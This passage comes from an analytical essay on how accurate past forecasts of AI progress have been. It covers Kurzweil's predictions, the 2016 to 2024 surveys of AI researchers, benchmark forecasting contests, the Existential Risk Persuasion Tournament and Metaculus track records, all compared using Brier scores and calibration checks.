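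The finding about experts was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Eight columns recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken the one for "expert authority", which had exactly 62 entries, as a list of experts. Several people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion and relied on their authority on another. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

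Armstrong then compared people by their actual background:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although some contain only a few people. People who work on AGI may be optimistic because they know more about it, or optimists may be more likely to choose that work. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right, or which group forecasts best.

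Predictions still cluster around twenty years after the correction, at least outside the last group, but this is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems. Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. She will give it a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, and she can consistently repeat that forecast every year until it arrives. On her view, there was an 18% chance that fifty years would pass without it (0.966^50 ≈ 0.18), so fifty years of repeating the forecast doesn't refute it. The forecast may still be bad, since she has learned nothing from half a century of research.

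AI Impacts also cleaned up the data, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. It removed duplicates, entries that weren't about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few predictions that the original search had missed, which left 65. AI Impacts also removed the results of large surveys. The original list appears to have counted Michie's entire poll as one prediction, with the same weight as a guess by Good.

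In the cleaned data, predictions from before and after 2000 look much alike, but all six from before 1980 expected AI sooner than the overall median of 30 years. If early and late forecasters had been equally optimistic, the chance of this would have been 1 in 64 (0.5^6). Early public predictions seem to have been unusually optimistic, but Michie's respondents, who outnumber these six people about ten to one, were not.

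### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Human-level AI is a poor test of forecasters because there is only one outcome to check. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* provides many more, with well over a hundred predictions for 2009 and about as many for 2019, on subjects from portable computers to warfare. He based them on the idea that information technology improves exponentially, which he had also used in the 1980s to predict correctly that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998.

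In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his 147 predictions for 2009, rating 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. He combined the first two groups to claim that 86% were correct. The predictions he called essentially correct came true a few years late, which he excused because the book they came from made predictions by decade.

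Armstrong asked volunteers for a second opinion on Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He split the predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded in random order on a five-point scale. They could count a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They gave 531 grades, and one volunteer graded every statement. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for the 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who gave 3,078 grades.

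| Grade | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

Volunteers rated 42% of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 true or weakly true, about half the rate he gave himself. A separate group of volunteers, who did not assess the predictions in random order, rated 30% true or weakly true.

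Much of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and those of Armstrong's volunteers comes from loose wording. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counted this as correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He accused critics of picking out his few failures, which is a fair complaint about anyone who checks only a handful of predictions, but Armstrong's volunteers graded the whole set.

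Kurzweil's score also depends on which predictions people grade. An article cited a Wikipedia list of his predictions to support the 86% figure. Luu checked that list in *Futurist predictions* and found 7% of the predictions accurate.

We can't judge Kurzweil's skill from these percentages, because nobody knows what a sensible baseline forecast would have scored. For example, he predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though most local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, which gives the forecast 50% even though its only bold claim failed. Among the 2019 predictions, the volunteers gave the best grade to the statement that the human underclass would still be an issue. They all agreed that five statements were false. Most of the five were about lifelike virtual contact between people, and they probably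 failed for the same reasons.

The drop from 42% to 24% fits a forecaster who expects change too soon, since that error has more time to grow in a longer forecast. Some readers of the 2019 results thought most of the 2009 predictions had come true by then. If they are right, Kurzweil may have been ten years early throughout, or progress may have gone at half the speed he expected, a pace multiplier of 0.5. Regrading the 2019 predictions could help distinguish these explanations, because most should be true by 2029 if he was ten years early, but only by 2039 if progress was half as fast as he expected.

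### Which predictions end up in a collection

Collections of old predictions contain mainly those that someone chose to publish and others chose to repeat. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no view on how fast the field would move, and sceptics may have had less reason than Simon to write one down. AI Impacts found that predictions in surveys tend to be about a decade later than those in public statements by similar people, as we would expect if people with exciting views are keener to share them.

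The dates in a collection of predictions also depend on who searches for them. By Muehlhauser's count, 23 of the 65 predictions in the cleaned collection came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists. MIRI paid for the search, and many of the interviews appeared on a website it had created. People from another field might have found predictions with quite different dates.

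A more basic problem is that human-level AI hasn't arrived yet under most definitions, so every prediction that it would arrive by a year now past has failed, however good the forecaster was. Only predictions that it would *not* arrive by a certain date could have come true, and those seldom appear in lists of famous AI predictions.

The failures are also unrepresentative of all the predictions that people made. Armstrong and Sotala thought that 15 failed predictions looked much like the whole set, and took this as a sign that newer predictions shared the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of three years one person predicts human-level AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30, and that we check at the end of 2010:

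| Year of prediction | "In 10 years" | "In 20 years" | "In 30 years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 1990 | Failed | Failed | Still open |
| 2000 | Failed | Still open | Still open |

The average prediction in every row puts human-level AI 20 years away, but the six failed predictions average about 17 years because those with shorter timelines reach their deadlines first. Someone who looked only at the failures would wrongly conclude that forecasters used to be more optimistic.

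People forget overly pessimistic predictions about AI more easily than overly optimistic ones. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translating between languages takes intuition, which he thought computers couldn't have. Millions of people now use computers to translate, but critics of AI forecasts quote Taube far less often than they quote Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

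## The 2016 survey of AI researchers and its dated milestones

A survey avoids some of the problems of collecting old predictions, because everyone answers the same questions at about the same time and the analysts keep all the answers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) responded. The invitation didn't mention the topic, so that people with strong views about it would be no more likely than others to reply.

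The researchers gave dates for 32 milestones and for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each milestone went to a random group of 24 to 52 researchers, who estimated when it would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

Grace and colleagues asked for these forecasts in two ways. Some respondents gave the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve of probability that rises over time. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The group's forecast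 date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

| Milestone | Years from 2016 to a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 3 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 9.6 |
| Produce a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 11.4 |
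| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 33 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 43.4 |
| HLMI | 45 |

The group expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, so checkers didn't have to wait long for evidence.

### Nine milestones expected, ten met

Levermore scored the forecasts in early 2023. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because none of the dates in the other framing had arrived. Since a feasible milestone could take a lab up to a year to reach, he treated anything that AI had publicly done by February 2023 as feasible a year earlier, about 5.5 years after the survey. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 milestones by then, and he judged that AI had met 10. Sorting his verdicts by the probability the researchers gave produces this table:

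| Probability of being feasible within 5.5 years | Milestones | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21. Another version of his article, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, has the same date and the same count of ten but gives a score of 0.19. Neither version explains the difference. His published medians and verdicts give 0.2125, so 0.21 is the safer figure. A single verdict could account for the gap, because a milestone with a 10% forecast adds 0.81 to the total if AI has met it and 0.01 if not, which changes the average over 32 forecasts by 0.025.

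The researchers' score of 0.21 was clearly better than the 0.31 someone would have scored by predicting that AI would meet none of the milestones. But it was only slightly better than the 0.22 someone would have scored by knowing only that about 9 of the 32 would happen and giving each a 28% chance. The researchers therefore did well almost entirely because they judged the overall pace correctly, and their score shows very little knowledge of which milestones would come first.

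Levermore was more impressed by how the researchers had ordered the milestones. He shuffled the forecasts among the milestones and got a much worse score, 0.31. But he did this only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The researchers still beat that average, so they probably had some idea of the order, but ten successes are too few to say much more. Levermore thought AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding and slower in games and robotics.

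He also tested whether the researchers had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall, by moving all their dates and scoring them again:

| Change to the time until each milestone | Brier score, first version | Brier score, other version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| No change | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | 0.26 |

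The original dates did best in both versions. But recalculating the last row from the published medians gives about 0.25, so the penalty for expecting faster progress may have been smaller than in either version. The difference between 0.21 and 0.25 amounts to one or two changed verdicts. The test is reasonable evidence that the researchers weren't wildly wrong about the next few years, but it doesn't show whether they should have expected somewhat faster progress.

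### Four milestones expected, two met

Another check of the same survey gave a similarly favourable result with very different numbers. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of milestones AI had reached by 1 January 2022 with the number the 2016 forecasts implied. The fitted curves give each milestone a probability of being reached by that date. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of milestones, and simulating the outcomes many times shows how much the actual number could vary by chance.

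The expected number of milestones met was 3.92, with a 95% range of 1 to 7. Zhang and colleagues counted two. In July 2019 a program called Pluribus beat top poker players, and in March 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on a set of Atari video games. Two is within the range, so they found no significant difference between forecast and outcome. But the range is so wide that they would have reached the same conclusion if AI had met one milestone or seven.

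Levermore put the expected number at 9 for almost the same date. He and Zhang and colleagues started from the same survey, but they used different answers and combined them differently. Zhang and colleagues used both framings, and took the median of the numbers that define each person's curve instead of averaging the curves. The choice of method can move a forecast by more than a decade:

| Milestone | Levermore's 50% date | Grace and colleagues' | Zhang and colleagues' |
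|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker | 2019 | Early 2020 | Mid-2021 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | Early 2025 | Late 2033 |
| Write a bestseller | 2046 | 2049 | 2059 |

The counts of successes differ too, because Zhang and colleagues counted only what AI had publicly achieved by the start of 2022, while Levermore allowed another year. Each check is internally consistent. But the researchers look far too pessimistic if we compare the lower forecast (about 4 milestones) with the higher count (10), and far too optimistic if we compare the higher forecast (9) with the lower count (2). The survey's good record therefore depends a lot on decisions the analysts made afterwards.

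### Disputes over what AI had done

The analysts also disagreed about individual milestones. Zhang and colleagues counted the Atari milestone as met, but Levermore did not. Scott Alexander, a writer on science and forecasting, graded the 2016 survey himself in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He agreed with Levermore about Atari but thought AI had begun writing good high-school essays in 2023, exactly when the researchers had expected. Levermore marked that milestone as unmet. Alexander was also inconsistent about two milestones, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video. He listed them as met when he graded the 2016 forecasts but as unmet when he graded those from a later survey.

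Levermore gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 for the number of milestones met. If the researchers had given each of the doubtful milestones a 10% chance, their score could range from about 0.14 if seven were met to 0.34 if fifteen were. A score of 0.14 would be impressive, while 0.34 would be worse than they would have got by saying 50% every time.

The count also depends on the date of the check. In Alexander's account, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was the first system to meet five of the ten milestones Levermore counted, such as answering factual questions better than an expert and explaining a program's moves in a game. If Levermore had checked a few months earlier, he might have counted only five, when eight or nine were expected.

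Some milestones may have been feasible even though nobody reached them. The researchers were most confident about poker and Angry Birds. They gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human Angry Birds players within six years, but it still hadn't done so by 2023. Zhang and colleagues note that most winners of the yearly Angry Birds contest came from universities, which have less computing power than large companies. We can't tell whether a well-funded lab could have won, though the contest's organisers suspected that current methods were poorly suited to the game.

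Levermore's scoring also can't measure errors in forecasts about the distant future. The median answer he used gave AI a 50% chance of routinely producing publishable mathematics by 2066. AI hadn't done so by 2023, so this forecast received almost no penalty, and the penalty would have been the same whether AI reached the milestone in 2026 or 2090.

### Future dates for past achievements

The strongest reason to doubt the researchers' foresight comes from the next survey. Grace repeated the questions in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers from the same two conferences, of whom only 45 had taken part in 2016. She kept the old milestones even when AI had already met them. Alexander compared the answers:

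| Milestone | Met | 50% date given in 2016 | 50% date given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2021 | 2020–21 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2022 | 2021 | 2026–27 |
| Explain its moves in a game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

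AI had already reached the first three when the researchers answered in 2022. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI had already done, and concluded that the question meant something harder. Alexander rules this out as the whole explanation by pointing to the five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey, which the researchers had expected to take between 4 and 10 years.

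Alexander suspects that many of the researchers chose a number of years that sounded right for an easy, medium or hard problem, instead of forecasting a date. If so, when a milestone arrives in 2023, a guess of "six years" will be only one year off if it was made in 2016 but five years off if it was made in 2022, though both guesses came from the same method. Between the two surveys, the median milestone moved three years further into the future. It would have stayed put if the researchers had kept to their dates, and moved six years if they had repeated the same number of years, so they seem to have done something about halfway between.

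Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected milestones and the order in which AI reached them. The two surveys had similar populations, questions and response rates, so if the 2016 respondents had real skill at dating milestones, we would expect the 2022 respondents to have at least some of it. The comparison doesn't prove that the 2016 result was luck, because few people answered both surveys, and the 2022 respondents could have been worse forecasters or less familiar with the latest systems.

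### All tasks or all occupations?

Even in 2016, researchers' answers depended on how the question was framed. They usually gave earlier dates when asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability (the fixed-probabilities framing) than when asked for the probability within a given number of years (the fixed-years framing). The median researcher gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years under the first framing but a 30% chance under the second. For a Top 40 song, the median chance within ten years was 50% under the first and 27.5% under the second. Levermore compared the framings on ten milestones and found that the fixed-years framing produced later forecasts for five, earlier forecasts for two and no difference for three. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear evidence about which framing is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

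The gap was much larger when some of the researchers were asked about occupations instead of tasks. The survey defined full automation of labour as the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. These researchers expected it in 122 years, compared with 45 years for HLMI. But if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do the tasks that make up every occupation, so full automation in this sense can't come later than HLMI.

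The two definitions may make people think about different things. According to Alexander, the question about full automation came after a list of specific jobs, and going through those may have brought to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not. That would be a reason to take the later date more seriously. But people may also picture machines replacing surgeons and judges, and so add decades for laws and customs that the question told them to leave out. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

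AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to both questions from a later survey and recommends reporting a range instead of a single year. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range reflects the researchers' uncertainty better than a single year would, but combining two contradictory answers doesn't make either of them more accurate.

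### What the moving median shows

Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers. The headline dates for the first three were:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

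The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. HLMI hasn't arrived, so we can't score either forecast or conclude that the researchers of 2022 were too pessimistic. The new date could be further from the truth than the old one. Even a well-calibrated forecaster changes her mind when she learns something surprising. Her revisions are evidence of poor calibration only if they keep going in the same direction, because she could then have predicted them and should have moved sooner. Two changes in the HLMI date, one of them by a single year, are too few to show such a pattern.

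The 13-year drop suggests that AI progress in those 14 months surprised researchers, which fits their poor forecasts of what ChatGPT could do. AI Impacts notes that part of the drop could also come from a change in who answered, since the 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two. In 2016, researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 44 years earlier than those whose first degree was from North America, so a modest change in the mix of respondents could move the median by several years. The drop is also much smaller than the 69-year gap between forecasts under the two definitions in the 2023 survey.

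A stable median isn't evidence of accuracy. The date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. Zhang and colleagues also got a stable date, 2060, in their 2019 survey, but they used a less demanding definition, under which machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker. When they put the original HLMI question to 49 people from the 2016 survey, the group's date went from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, this could be chance, but it shows that forecasts can change a lot while the overall median stays steady.

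The milestone results can't establish whether the HLMI dates are accurate. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between when respondents expected the milestones and when they expected HLMI, so researchers who were right about the essay and poker milestones would not necessarily forecast HLMI better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the related point that experts have no track record of forecasting AGI, however well they know current systems.

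Forecasts of events that have since happened are better evidence of error than a change in the median forecast. Grace's fourth survey, from December 2024, whose results AI Impacts published in September 2026, includes one such forecast. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the survey's more than 1,000 participants gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, and that AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

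## Benchmark forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

Forecasts of benchmark scores leave less room for dispute than the 2016 survey, whose checkers disagreed about whether AI could write a good essay. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest to forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

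### Steinhardt's contest

The forecasters used Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate probabilities, and between 60 and 70 took part. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $80 per person, with larger payouts for the later years. Forecasters gave probabilities for a range of scores, so Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, could check whether the first results fell inside their 90% intervals:

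| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, up to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | Recognising images changed to mislead the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

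If the intervals were well calibrated and the four results were unrelated, two or more results would fall outside their intervals only about 5% of the time, so the forecasters were probably overconfident.

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt, whose group had created the benchmark, found even this pace surprisingly fast. At least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. AI then reached 50.3% in under a year, a score the forecasters had expected around mid-2025, which gives a pace multiplier of roughly 4.

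The record came from Minerva, a model that Google published on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have counted as too optimistic. A single year's result is therefore weak evidence of how good the forecasts were. But by June 2023 the record was 69.6%, more than three times the 21% that the forecasters had predicted for that date back in 2021, so they had clearly underestimated progress on MATH.

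Better pay and software would probably not have kept Hypermind's forecasters from underestimating progress on MATH. The prizes were small, and the website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. But Eli Lifland, who took part, thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. (For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that a wider range would have included the result.) Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH record in 2026, using software without such a limit. AI's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

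### The second year

In July 2022, just after Minerva was released, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The actual results were 69.6% on MATH, at his 41st percentile, and 86.4% on MMLU, at his 66th. The Metaculus community did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer, and the MATH result fell within their range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. Their median for MMLU in July had been 72.5%. Steinhardt thought at the time that this was too low, because he estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

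*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that Metaculus and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Two results for each forecaster are very little evidence of calibration, but Steinhardt also published his reasoning, which can be checked too. For MATH, he listed ways researchers might improve on Minerva and estimated how much each would add. He found it easy to imagine a gain of 14 points, and the actual gain was about 19. Most of the improvements on his list happened, though he had forgotten that larger models would also learn from more data.

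This method is only as good as the forecaster's list of possible improvements. Steinhardt made his list after Minerva had shown what worked. A year earlier, he had thought the crowd's forecasts for MATH were too high, so his success in 2023 doesn't show that he could have predicted Minerva.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity and many nearer-term events. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 89 were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear weapons.

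*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a four-stage process. Participants first submitted their own forecasts, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the participants debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

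By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress. (QuALITY is a reading test with questions about long texts.)

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
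| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These percentages look worse than they are. For the benchmarks, they are presumably the chances forecasters gave of a score at least as high as the one AI reached. When the threshold is set afterward at the actual result, a well-calibrated forecaster's percentages would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, with an average of 50%. Over four unrelated questions, her average would be as low as the experts' 24.6% about 4% of the time, and as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about 0.1% of the time.

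But the questions were related, since progress in language models drove all four results. If the four results count as a single surprise, the experts' average is not unusual, and the superforecasters' average is a miss that a well-calibrated forecaster would make about one time in ten.

On the olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% gives a Brier score of 0.84, about the same as Christiano's, and the superforecasters' 2.3% gives 0.95. Christiano's method of comparing probabilities favors the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of 3.7 on this one event.

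In their first forecasts, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at only 55%, apparently because they didn't know that Minerva had already scored 50.3%. They raised their forecasts considerably by October, and some participants cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning. Even so, the superforecasters gave only a 9.3% chance to the score AI reached in 2024.

In 2022, Steinhardt guessed from informal conversations that most machine learning researchers would have forecast even worse than Hypermind's participants. But AI experts who had to write down probabilities for a tournament did better than the generalists. He thinks extra effort explains part of the difference, and that experts who volunteer forecasts may also be more accurate than those who don't.

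### Equal scores over all 38 questions

Experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters had almost the same accuracy over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant.

The two groups came out level partly because the experts' lead on AI didn't extend to climate technology:

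| Quantity in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in a year | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Someone deciding whose forecasts to trust on a new AI benchmark should therefore look at the AI questions separately, though there are few of them.

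Individually, neither experts nor superforecasters beat the two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". The baselines did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, a skilled forecaster can add little, and any unnecessary adjustment makes the forecast less accurate.

The median of many people's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. That is more than five times the largest gap between groups, so combining forecasts mattered much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. There was weak evidence that these medians beat a forecast of no change, but they did not beat a forecast that the trend would continue. A median cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating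 how fast MATH scores would rise.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future to believe. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed either side's views. If the more accurate forecasters had been more worried than the rest, or less worried, that would have been a reason to give their views more weight.

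The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-run skill may still be relevant to long-run questions. Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill imprecisely, which would hide a weak link, and someone who forecasts hydrogen prices well may have no special insight into AI. But nobody can cite these results as evidence that better forecasters share their view of the risks.

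More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Is a Brier score of 0.207 near chance?

Metaculus offers a longer record, with forecasts from thousands of people on many AI questions. In *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (March 2023), Grilo reported that the community's Brier score was 0.126 over all questions but 0.237 on those in the "artificial intelligence" category. He called this close to random, since always answering 50% earns 0.25. A forecaster who knew in advance that 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions in this category would resolve yes, and gave each one that probability, would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community.

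Metaculus replied with a review of all its resolved AI questions, including those in other categories. Its community forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The site also computes the "Metaculus Prediction", which favours people with good records and moves the result further from 50%. Their scores were:

| | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
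| Community | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The score for numerical questions extends the Brier score. For every possible x, a forecast implies a probability that the answer will be at most x, and the score is the average of the Brier scores of these probabilities. The uninformed baseline spreads its probability evenly over the allowed range.

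Metaculus argued that a score of 0.207 was far from chance. Even a perfect forecaster scores worse than that on average for events whose true probability is between about 30% and 70%. For example, forecasting 40% for an event with a 40% chance gives an average score of 0.24. Metaculus also simulated results for the 64 questions assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

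The simulation shows that the score is compatible with good calibration, but a forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. Grilo's follow-up, *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, gives a slightly different score of 0.210 and a more intuitive way to interpret it. Someone would get the same score by assigning 54.2% to everything that happened and 45.8% to everything that didn't. The community therefore did only slightly better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

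These scores also average over the whole time a question was open, including the last weeks, when the answer may be nearly obvious. In reply to a reader, Grilo listed scores in the "artificial intelligence" category by how long before the answer people made the forecasts:

| Time before the answer | Questions | Community | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| One month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
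| Six months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| One year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

A year ahead, the community median did no better than always forecasting 50%. The Metaculus Prediction did much better at every time horizon, which suggests that the forecasters had useful knowledge that a simple median didn't capture. Its scores improved at longer horizons, but each row covers different questions, and questions that stay open longer tend to be about less likely events, which are easier to score well on. The last row has only 13 questions, so none of this is certain.

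### Too slow on benchmarks, too fast elsewhere

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested whether forecasters expected too much progress or too little, which a single accuracy score can't show. He used 111 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. For each of those 69, he found the percentile of the Metaculus Prediction at which the true answer fell. If the forecasts were unbiased, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

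Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Because these errors were in opposite directions, the overall result across all questions hid them. Metaculus also slightly overestimated economic measures, though that could be chance. Prieto was about 80% confident that the bias on benchmarks was real.

He gave the other errors less weight. Some of the biggest misses on computing came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which he blamed on supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Other questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. The tournament's participants also misjudged the price of computing power, which soon fell outside their 90% interval, according to *Summary of posts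 on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

Prieto also concluded that Metaculus only narrowly beat chance on these questions. It typically gave the true answer about 1.6 times as much probability as an even spread would have, compared with 4.5 times for all numerical questions on the site. About 70% of its forecasts beat an even spread. Peter Mühlbacher, a Metaculus employee who co-wrote the site's review, replied that 70% can be excellent. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two times in three, because the dice sometimes land on an unlikely total. He also thought the comparison with the rest of the site was unfair, since many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known. Prieto agreed this was an important caveat.

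Older questions on the site also show errors in both directions. Of 41 yes-or-no questions about AI developments that had resolved by mid-2021, the median forecasts implied that about 17 would resolve yes, and 11 did. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions unrelated, so few would resolve yes only about 2.5% of the time. Of 16 numerical questions, only two had answers inside the forecasters' 50% intervals, compared with an expected eight or so. Progress was faster than expected on half of the 16 and slower on the other half. The forecasters' main fault on numerical questions was therefore overconfidence, not a general tendency to expect slow progress.

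### Why the language benchmarks moved so fast

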